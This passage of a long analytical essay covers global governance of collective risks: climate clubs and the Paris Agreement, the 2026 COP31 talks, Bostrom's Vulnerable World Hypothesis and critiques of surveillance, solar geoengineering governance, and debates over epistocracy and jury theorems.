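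Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, using real data on trade and emissions. He tried four carbon prices, each with tariffs from zero to 10% on all imports from non-members. With no tariff, no region joined. At $12.50 or $25 a tonne, every region joined if the tariff was 2% or more. At $50, a tariff of 5% achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100 the club mostly failed, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price but the cost of facing a tariff does not. So few regions joined that the tariffs hardly hurt those outside.

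That last result is a serious problem for the proposal. Even if every region joined a club with a $50 carbon price, emissions would fall only 36% below what they would otherwise be, and the Paris goals require them to fall close to zero. In 2023 the EPA estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. If that is right, the efficient price is well above the range in which Nordhaus's club holds together. Cheaper technology helps by lowering the cost of joining, and Nordhaus's results depend heavily on how much emission cuts cost.

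Nordhaus also assumes that nobody retaliates and that countries amend trade law to allow the tariffs. The WTO normally decides by consensus, so the club would need the consent of the countries it meant to penalise. Retaliation could start a trade war, and Nordhaus himself warns about the danger to the trading system. Lashkaripour's more recent estimate of what a club could achieve is encouraging, but it also comes from a model, and no government has yet tried a club like this.

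### What states have done since Paris

The Paris Agreement, by contrast, lets each country decide what to promise. Countries must submit a new pledge every five years but face no penalty for missing it. In Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), Nordhaus blames such voluntary arrangements for free riding. Barrett tested the design in an experimental game. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he concluded that the agreement does not give countries the assurance they need that others will act.

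Projections of warming have still improved. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the projections for this century were 3–3.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated about 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3–2.5°C if governments keep every pledge. Cheap solar and wind power explain some of the improvement, and nobody knows how much would have happened without the agreement, but there would have been less if every government had simply relied on the others to cut emissions.

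The United States left the Paris Agreement under Donald Trump in November 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden three months later, and left again in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, under which the agreement was made. Other countries imposed no penalty, and none left after the first American withdrawal, although the simplest version of the free-riding argument suggests that some would have.

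The EU has come closest to imposing a cost on outsiders. Since January 2026 its carbon border charge has applied to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers pay roughly what European producers pay for the same emissions, minus any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid at home. This gives foreign governments a reason to set their own carbon price, since they would then collect the money themselves. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, perhaps partly because of the charge.

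But the charge is much weaker than a club tariff. It covers only emissions from goods that enter Europe, and most emissions come from things that countries don't export. Nordhaus points out that the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a charge barely affects its coal plants. He prefers a tariff on all imports because it penalises a country for all its emissions.

COP31, the latest UN climate conference, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, blame the EU for threatening to walk out (*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU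 brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026). They say many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weaknesses.

This time, countries that wanted a stronger text used the consensus rule to block a weak one, though critics usually blame that rule for weak agreements. The weak text might well have passed by majority vote. Governments also couldn't agree on how to change the talks' decision-making rules, and put the question off until next year. The talks began more than thirty years ago but still run on draft rules of procedure, because countries have never agreed on when they may vote.

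The conference still reached agreement on 36 issues by the organisers' count (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*), though Carbon Brief describes some of the main results as limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries adopted a target for electricity to supply 35% of the energy people use by 2035, and growing groups of countries promoted plans for moving away from fossil fuels. This is polycentric governance on a large scale. The countries that joined could act without Saudi Arabia's consent, but their promises put no pressure on Saudi Arabia.

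### Who holds power when nobody is in charge

A club avoids a world ruler, but it can still concentrate power. If the United States, the EU and a few other rich economies set the carbon price and the tariff, they would decide how much everyone else has to pay. In one version of Nordhaus's model, the best carbon price is $38 a tonne for the EU and $28 for the United States, but only $14 for China and $9 for South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on coal. South Africa would lose under several versions of the club. Every region in the model still prefers a club with a modest carbon price to the present situation, because all gain from less warming. But a club of rich countries would have little reason to keep the price modest for South Africa's sake.

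Members could gain from the penalties themselves. In one of Nordhaus's examples, the United States is deciding whether to join a club of the other rich countries that charges nonmembers a 4% tariff. Joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out, and $36.7 billion of the benefits of membership would come from taxing imports from nonmembers. Countries that gain this much from the tariff might make less effort to admit new members.

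Barrett asks who should decide what a particular country ought to do and how severely it should be punished. Developing countries ask much the same about the European charge. Chatterjee and Kung report that these countries found the Antalya text lacking on several subjects, including the harm from such "unilateral trade measures". The countries have a strong case on fairness. Stoddard and colleagues calculate that since 1990, people in rich countries have each emitted close to 40 times as much carbon dioxide as people in the least developed ones. An Indian steelworker whose employer loses orders because of the charge also can't vote in European elections. India could complain to the WTO, but a losing country can stall a case by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has not worked since 2019, when the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

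A club is still less dangerous than a single global authority in one important way, because countries can stay out and pay the tariff, or leave if the other members abuse their position. That protection is worth more to China than to a small country that sells most of its exports to Europe. The Montreal Protocol offers a better safeguard by giving developing countries half the seats on the committee that runs its fund, so the countries that receive the money help decide how to spend it. This is close to Ostrom's principle that users should have a say. The EU could do something similar by giving poorer exporters back the money from its charge, under rules they had helped to write.

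When decisions are spread across many governments, none of them may be answerable for the result. The 1988 conference in Toronto proposed that the world cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. Barrett reports that by 2004 they had risen by 32%, yet no government had broken a promise, because the target was for the world as a whole and not for any one country. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg then adopted the same target for themselves, so their voters knew whom to hold responsible when all four missed it.

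National courts can sometimes enforce such a promise. In 2019 the Dutch supreme court ordered the government to cut emissions by at least a quarter from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that every state has a legal duty to prevent serious harm to the climate, but its opinion is not binding, and the court can hear a case against a state only if that state consents. A government may therefore have to answer in its own courts for missing its target, but there is no one to sue if every country meets its target and the targets are too low to stop the warming.

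## Whether extreme technological risks call for world-level authority

Treaties and clubs can tolerate a few countries staying outside, because a small country that keeps burning coal does limited damage. But if a technology let one person kill millions, a single careless country might be enough to cause disaster. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that such a technology could call for authority over the whole world.

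### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

His main example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long or confiscate all the glass, and a few people would use the weapon out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

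The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot police their people well enough to stop nearly every serious crime. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

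He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A 15% death toll is far short of extinction, but as a share of population it is more than double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. He set the threshold there because even people who dislike surveillance or world government might accept them to prevent something this bad.

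### What each danger would require

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, and more authority would help with each in a different way.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Stronger policing within states | Stronger governance between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Essential | Needed if any state refuses to police |
| Safe first strike | A few powerful states gain by attacking first | Little help, and perhaps harmful | Essential |
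| Worse global warming | Very many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Mostly unnecessary | Needed to make every state do its part |
| Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden and fatal flaw | Little help | Useful only if it makes everyone more careful |

The strangelets scenario takes its name from an imaginary physics experiment that converts the Earth into another form of matter. Experts do misjudge what experiments will do. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

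In the "safe first strike" scenario, each side in a cold war could destroy the other's weapons by attacking first, so both would be afraid to wait. Better policing at home would not help. Bostrom observes that strong states have fought the bloodiest wars, since they were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

"Worse global warming" is the scenario closest to the real climate. Bostrom imagines that greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C, fossil fuels are cheaper, and clean energy is harder to develop. He suspects that half the world's people would do something to save less than 1% of their income, even if it was disastrous for so many to do it. But governments would not have to watch everyone, because emissions take time to build up and polluters can pay afterwards. The hard part is getting enough states to make them pay. Trade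 penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol might do that, and he acknowledges that the protocol worked for ozone. So even this much worse climate would not clearly need a world government.

Only "easy nukes" calls for extreme surveillance. Bostrom pictures everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, a name he chose to sound Orwellian. Software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers could then question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. If one attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to take part, including those whose constitutions protect privacy. He thinks the world might then need both extreme policing and an authority able to impose it on unwilling states. Under his hypothesis, that authority could be a single superpower and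 would not have to be legitimate.

### From the hypothesis to a world authority

Someone who wants to build such an authority has to defend several claims:

1. Some future technology will make devastation extremely likely unless policing, world governance or both become much stronger.
2. Nobody can stop that technology from arriving.
3. Narrower safeguards will not be enough.
4. Strong policing and world governance would prevent the devastation.
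5. They would do less harm than they prevented.

Bostrom argues for the middle three. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether the remedy would do more harm than good. His argument gives no reason to build a world authority if the hypothesis is false, but if it might be true, he says, the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

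In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable to small groups. He has yet to see a data series that shows them doing increasing damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons using an index of lethality and found a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

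This is good evidence against a steady trend towards easy nukes, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, which no trend would reveal in advance. However, the hypothesis could be true even if the black ball is 500 years away, in which case an authority built today would expose people to five centuries of possible abuse before it did any good. Bostrom replies that the world might have only days or hours of warning, while a surveillance system would take years to build. That may be true, but the same reasoning would have supported building one in 1950.

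### Whether people can stop a dangerous technology

Cremer and Kemp think scholars of existential risk dismiss this option too quickly. Their example is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and in 1976 governments agreed on a treaty banning hostile changes to the environment. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research.

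Bostrom argues that stopping technology altogether would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which he would consider a catastrophe itself. But he supports holding back particular technologies, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, and speeding up protective ones. So the disagreement is mostly about how much selective limits can achieve. Weather modification was easy to limit because its military value was doubtful. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. States will probably struggle to maintain a ban on something useful and easy to hide unless inspectors can enter laboratories, which already requires modest international authority.

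In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests mapping possible technologies in advance to identify the black balls. He compares this to a mechanic who can find a fault without knowing every detail of the car. But mechanics learn from thousands of faulty cars, and we have no known black balls to learn from. Attackers could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies.

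Ćirković would also try to shrink the apocalyptic residual. He argues that totalitarianism produces many of the people who want destruction, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for this. Bostrom had also already estimated that halving the number of such people would reduce the danger from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. A weapon that lets one person kill a million people might, about as plausibly, let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, a range of about four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers only matters for weapons within a factor of two of the danger threshold, which is about 8% of that range. By the same arithmetic, a repressive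 world state that doubled the number of would-be attackers would add little to this danger.

The remaining option is narrower safeguards. Bostrom recommends several, including background checks for staff in some laboratories, better air filtration, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it. He warns that these cover only some of the possible dangers. Their large advantage is that a government can drop a laboratory rule that doesn't work, while a world authority may be impossible to remove. Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law", because extreme scenarios that favour more government are hard to weigh against extreme scenarios that favour less.

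### Whether the watchers would keep people safe

Surveillance would have to be extraordinarily accurate to prevent attacks with easy nukes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and if surveillance missed 1% of them, 80 cities could still be destroyed. He expects that after a few attacks the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even then, the 800,000 innocent prisoners would be only one in 10,000 people, and no known method of predicting such a rare intention is close to that accurate. Monitoring what people physically do might work better than predicting their intentions, provided that building the weapon looks different from ordinary activity.

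Cremer and Kemp say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. In 2014 an official oversight board found no case in which the government's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the country. The board also found that a programme aimed at particular foreigners had been valuable. Targeted surveillance may therefore work much better than watching everyone, but in the easy-nukes scenario nobody knows whom to target.

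A world authority that watches for dangerous technology may also be the source of the danger, as Cremer and Kemp say of those who run surveillance today. It would probably need dangerous technology of its own, and Bostrom suggests it might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rebuild an arsenal. One arsenal could well be safer than nine competing ones. But the authority would have a reason to keep developing weapons that no rebel could match, and no outsider could inspect it.

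### The stomp reflex

The IPCC treats the response to a danger as one part of the risk, along with the hazard and people's exposure and vulnerability to it. Cremer and Kemp complain that research on existential risk has mostly ignored the risk that responses create. A world surveillance system would create a lot of this risk, because it could be most dangerous when it worked perfectly and the wrong people controlled it.

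They also describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to a frightening danger by using emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide how they use it. They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. The government later used one of its provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned the details only when Edward Snowden leaked them in 2013. Congress ended the programme in 2015, more than a decade after it passed the Act.

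The word "reflex" makes the response sound more automatic than it is. Many governments reacted too slowly to Covid-19 in early 2020, and many later let their emergency powers lapse. Still, a world authority with a stomp reflex would be unusually dangerous, because there would be no foreign newspaper to leak to and no other country to offer the leaker asylum.

Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", but his defenders say this misrepresents him. One of them, commenting on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, says Bostrom discusses the downsides himself and would agree that surveillance and totalitarianism carry enormous risks. The defenders are right about what Bostrom wrote. He says that surveillance could help despots or an intolerant majority, and that a captured world government might permanently end political progress.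 He also suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system could operate.

Cremer and Kemp anticipated this reply. They note that Bostrom published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top, and promoted the idea in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. This is a fair complaint about how politicians might use the paper, but it isn't a flaw in the argument. Hanson's criticism is more useful. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government because he considers them well known, but Hanson thinks anyone who looks for new benefits should also look for new dangers.

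### A tyranny without rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan warned in 2008 that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government that then turns totalitarian. People who want countries to unite against threats to humanity, he wrote, should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". The passage is from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, and he quotes it on the blog Econlib (2008).

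80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's case that totalitarian regimes have ended because foreign enemies defeated them or because a new leader changed course, sometimes with help from news of freer countries. Nazi Germany was defeated, and the Soviet Union changed course under Mikhail Gorbachev. In what seems to be an early draft of the chapter, quoted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a regime with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world, or it will fall dangerously behind. But those who learn about freer countries may lose faith in the system. A world state would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant.

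North Korea is a difficult case for this theory because it has lasted since 1948 next to a much richer and freer country. It fell far behind, as Caplan would predict, but it now has nuclear weapons to deter anyone who might exploit that. So competition from outside doesn't reliably end tyrannies, though removing it would still take away one of the few things that sometimes ends them.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that ordinary people harmed by a world government's policies could not escape by moving abroad. Many people already can't move abroad because other countries refuse to admit them, but refugees from dictatorships can at least try.

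Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits this involves guesswork, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger. Others think the danger is easy to overstate. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, notes that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and considers this path a series of unlikely steps. *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* argues that people believe dictatorships are stable partly because of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a novel that predicted the course of communism badly. These are good reasons to doubt that tyranny will take over the world by itself, but they are less reassuring about a world authority that governments build on purpose, because then the regime would not have to conquer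 anyone.

### When the bargain would pay

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 10% without a world authority and 2% with one, but the authority may become a lasting tyranny. Suppose also that the tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, and that the two never happen together. The authority lowers the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, but each percentage point of tyranny risk cancels half a point of that benefit. Creating the authority therefore reduces expected harm only if the chance of tyranny is below 16%.

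In general, the limit is the reduction in catastrophe risk divided by how bad tyranny is compared with catastrophe.

| Catastrophe risk without the authority | Catastrophe risk with it | How bad tyranny is (catastrophe = 1) | Tyranny must be less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.5 | 16% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 3% | 1% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.25 | 32% |
| 10% | 2% | 1 | 8% |
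| 10% | 2% | 2 | 4% |

Nobody knows any of these inputs. Cremer and Kemp cite estimates of the danger this century that range from one in six for an existential catastrophe to one in two for collapse or extinction. These are personal judgements, since no such catastrophe has happened. No world authority has existed either, so nobody can measure how much it would reduce the danger or how often it would turn into a tyranny. Caplan's 5% doesn't tell us how often that would happen, because it covers a thousand years and includes futures in which nobody builds a world authority.

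How bad tyranny would be is partly a moral question, and the answer depends on the catastrophe it is compared with. If the alternative is extinction, it seems reasonable to count a lasting tyranny as half as bad. But Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of humanity, after which the survivors might rebuild within a century or two. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years could easily be worse, and the limit would then fall to 8% or less. Someone who thinks a world authority is worth the risk of tyranny should therefore say whether it is meant to prevent extinction or a smaller catastrophe.

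The calculation also compares a world authority only with doing nothing. If treaties and laboratory rules could reduce the danger from 10% to 5% with hardly any risk of tyranny, the authority would reduce it by only another 3 percentage points, and the limit would fall from 16% to 6%.

### Cooling the planet on behalf of everyone

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The method scientists discuss most would use aircraft to release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it would form tiny reflective droplets. Volcanoes can also put sulphur dioxide there, and after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or so. Solar geoengineering doesn't remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep growing more acidic.

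It is also cheap. In 2018 the researchers Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a gradual programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year over its first 15 years, which dozens of countries could afford. This reverses the usual climate problem, in which nobody wants to pay. The economist Martin Weitzman called it a "free driver" problem, because the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone.

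Countries would disagree about the right temperature, and some could suffer from the attempt. In climate models, releasing the particles only in the northern hemisphere can reduce rainfall in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. One country might still act alone, and Bostrom notes that the chance of this approaches certainty as the number of independent actors grows. If 20 states could start a programme and each independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 64%. Real states are less independent, since they watch each other and fear retaliation. A small country probably couldn't keep a fleet flying for decades if the great powers objected, but a great power might be able to.

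Bostrom says that warming might threaten civilisation only if geoengineering were impossible, but he also warns against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals change the climate on their own. Cremer and Kemp use geoengineering to illustrate response risk. If a war, a solar flare or a volcanic eruption stopped a cooling programme for a long time, the warming it had been offsetting would occur quickly, an effect known as termination shock. The particles that aircraft release to cool the planet stay up for a year or two, so other countries would have some time to restart the flights, but a nuclear war might prevent them from doing so.

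### Who would decide on geoengineering

Existing law leaves the decision largely open. The 1976 treaty that Cremer and Kemp praise bans military and other hostile uses, so it doesn't clearly cover a country that cools the planet to protect its own harvests. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention called for no geoengineering beyond small studies until there was enough science to justify it, but that decision isn't binding and the United States isn't a member. In 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on the subject, then withdrew the proposal because governments couldn't agree.

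Proposals for solar geoengineering range from more research to a complete ban. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended that the government spend $100–200 million over five years on research, with a way to stop if the results were bad. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and officials, called for more research along with a moratorium on deployment and on large outdoor tests. The European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment in 2024. In 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced £57 million for projects that included small outdoor experiments.

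Others want governments to promise never to use it. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement, under which states would refuse to deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. Hundreds of academics have signed in support, and African environment ministers backed the idea in 2023. Supporters argue that no existing institution could govern the technology fairly, and that the prospect of using it gives polluters an excuse to delay cutting emissions.

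A ban would also carry a risk. If a heatwave killed millions of people in India, its government might start cooling the planet even if it had signed a ban, and it would know less about the side effects if research had been banned too. A moratorium on deployment that still allows open research seems better for now, although research could make deployment more tempting. Private companies make the question more urgent. Mexico said in 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering after a small American company released balloons carrying sulphur there without permission. In 2025 another company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop the technology.

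Countries could enforce a moratorium on solar geoengineering without a world government, because aircraft that fly daily for years are hard to hide and other states could threaten trade penalties against whoever sent them. Going ahead would take more authority, because someone would have to choose the temperature and compensate the losers. Weitzman proposed a vote in which more cooling would need a large majority. Requiring broad consent makes more sense for cooling than for emission cuts, where a veto usually protects the country doing the damage. But consent would be hard to withdraw, because an abrupt stop after several decades of cooling could bring rapid warming. Other countries might therefore have to put up with whoever ran the programme, even if they ran it badly.

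## Rule by experts or decisions by ordinary citizens

Climate scientists know far more than voters about what cooling the planet would do, but voters would live with the result, so it isn't obvious which group should choose the temperature. The philosopher Jason Brennan has made the best-known recent case for giving more power to people who know more.

### The case for epistocracy

Brennan's book *Against Democracy* (2016) defends epistocracy, and his argument begins with juries. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan imagines three juries. One ignores the trial and convicts anyway, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. In his view, a defendant should not have to accept such a verdict even if it is correct, because the jury reached it in an unacceptable way. He concludes that people have a right not to lose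 their life, liberty or property through incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. He argues that voters also make such decisions, and that governments impose the results by force.

He does not want a philosopher king. *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post that includes part of a draft of the book, lists five forms of epistocracy. A country could let only competent people vote, or give them extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed. It could weight each vote by the voter's score in a quiz on basic political facts. It could draw several thousand people by lot and let them vote after some training. Or it could keep ordinary elections and let a council of competent people veto laws. Most of these would leave power with a great many people. The veto council seems unsuited to collective risks, because it could stop a reckless law but not make a reluctant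 parliament pass a carbon tax.

Brennan thinks there are good grounds to expect some form of epistocracy to outperform democracy, but admits that nobody has tried the most promising forms. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, agrees with much of his criticism of voters but doubts that anyone knows enough to make epistocracy work well. The party in power would want to write the quiz. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting until Congress banned the tests in 1965.

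The jury analogy also supports citizens' assemblies, since a jury is much closer to one than to a voting exam. Courts pick ordinary people at random rather than for their expertise, remove those who are clearly biased, and make the rest listen to evidence before they decide.

### Why knowing more may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what governments should do. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argues that this doesn't entitle them to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, we would have to decide whether Catholicism is true before we could say whether Catholics may rule everyone else. Estlund thinks expertise justifies power only if people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones, could accept the claim to expertise.

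Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), applies this test to Mill's extra votes. He grants that a country would govern itself better if more of its people were well educated. But it doesn't follow that today's educated citizens would govern better than the whole population, because they may have other traits that distort their judgement. Graduates tend to earn more and fly more, for instance, so giving them extra votes might make it harder to tax flights even if they understand the climate better. A statistician can adjust for income, race and sex, but Estlund thinks reasonable people could still suspect a bias that nobody has identified yet.

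Brennan replies that epistocrats need only claim that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that experts have a right to rule. He compares this to a state taking away a dangerous driver's licence, which gives good drivers no authority over him. The comparison is imperfect, because when a state takes away someone's vote, the remaining voters do gain power over him.

Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's test would also rule out democracy, since reasonable people can object to majority rule. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund accepts that a majority bosses people too, and says that some bosses can be legitimate. Majority rule at least doesn't require anyone to agree that their neighbour is a better judge than they are. That is an advantage, but it probably doesn't rule out every expert body with a narrow task, such as a central bank.

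*Authority and Expertise* adds a practical difficulty. Even citizens who would do well to follow experts may have reason to follow different ones, so no single group of experts can claim everyone's obedience.

### Questions of fact and questions of acceptable risk

Suppose a country has to choose between two ways of generating electricity. The first kills ten people a year through air pollution. The second kills nobody in a normal year but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 5,000, which averages five deaths a year. Engineers and doctors are the right people to estimate these numbers. But people who understand and accept the estimates can still disagree about which option to choose. Someone who wants the fewest expected deaths will choose the second, while someone who most wants to avoid a disaster may choose the first.

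Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from arguments about which futures are worth protecting, although they accept that values will always affect risk analysis to some extent. For example, the EPA's estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage discounts future harm by roughly 2% a year. At 1.5%, the estimate rises to about $340. Economists can calculate both figures, but choosing between them is partly a moral question about how much weight the people of 2150 deserve.

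An expert body can be very useful without making such choices. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, propose one for New Zealand that would look for extreme risks across all government departments, independently of party politics. They report that before Covid-19 the country's pandemic plan dealt narrowly with influenza, and that decision makers had not considered closing the border, which turned out to be among the most effective measures. They also criticise the government for keeping its national register of risks secret. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. In 2021, for example, campaigners took New Zealand's Climate Change Commission to court, alleging an error in its calculations.

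This division of labour seems right but is hard to maintain, because experts who decide which dangers to study also influence which ones politicians worry about.

### When a majority is more reliable than its members

Some defenders of democracy argue that ordinary people are better judges than experts, if there are enough of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the oldest version of this argument, a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their votes are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

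If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, on average about 551 of them vote correctly, 50 more than the 501 needed for a majority. Chance typically shifts that total by only about 16 votes, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But the theorem also implies that if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority is almost always wrong.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their votes still aren't independent if they all rely on the same information. Suppose everyone follows the same news, which is accurate on about 80% of issues. Each voter has a 65% chance of being right when the news is accurate, but only a 15% chance when it is misleading. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall. But the majority in a large electorate will be right almost whenever the news is accurate and wrong almost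 whenever it isn't, so it will be right only about 80% of the time, however many people vote.

| Number of voters | Each right 55% of the time, independently | Each right 45% of the time, independently | Each right 55% of the time, all following the same news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 80% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 80% |

Adding voters doesn't help once they share a source of error. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors and members of many expert panels usually do. An oil company that spreads doubt about climate science can mislead millions of voters in the same direction, so it does more harm than the simple version of Condorcet's jury theorem suggests.

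Experts also share sources of error. In early 2020 many health agencies advised the public against wearing masks, partly because they underestimated how far the virus spread through the air. Asking more officials from those agencies would not have helped much.

The theorem applies only if one answer is correct. It may apply to whether a dam will hold, but it is much less clear that it applies to whether a town should accept a small risk of flooding in return for cheap electricity.

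### Whether diversity beats ability

In 2004 the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published a result that they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, illustrates it with a problem that has four possible solutions, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Ann can improve the 1/4 solution to the 1/2 one, and the 3/4 solution to the best, but she can't improve the 1/2 solution. Bob can improve only the 1/2 solution, which he turns into the 3/4 one. Ann is better on average, but if she starts from the worst solution, she gets stuck at 1/2, and so would a hundred copies of her. If Bob joins her, he moves the group from 1/2 to 3/4, and Ann then moves it to 1.

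Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation. They placed 2,000 values in a circle and created 6,840 simple programs to search for the highest, each using a different set of three step sizes. A team of ten programs picked at random did better than a team of the ten that did best individually. Hong and Page attributed this to the best programs being similar and so getting stuck in the same places.

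Hélène Landemore built a defence of democracy partly on this theorem. If a group's success depends more on how differently its members think than on how able each one is, a large and inclusive group should on average decide better than a few wise people. She also argues that choosing people by lot is a good way to get a variety of thinkers. Cremer and Kemp rely on the theorem and on Landemore's work when they say that democratic procedures have the best chance of finding the right path through catastrophic risks.

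The mathematics doesn't support so strong a claim. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) shows that the theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that no program can always solve the problem alone, but that all of them together always can. They then compare a random group, large enough to contain at least one of every program, with a group made up entirely of copies of the best one. For six kinds of program, Thompson compares this to throwing a die 50 times to choose the first group, then 10,000 times and keeping only the 50 best results for the second. The first group nearly always contains all six kinds, including the best, so it wins. The comparison relies on having many identical copies of each program, and job applicants and voters aren't identical in this way.

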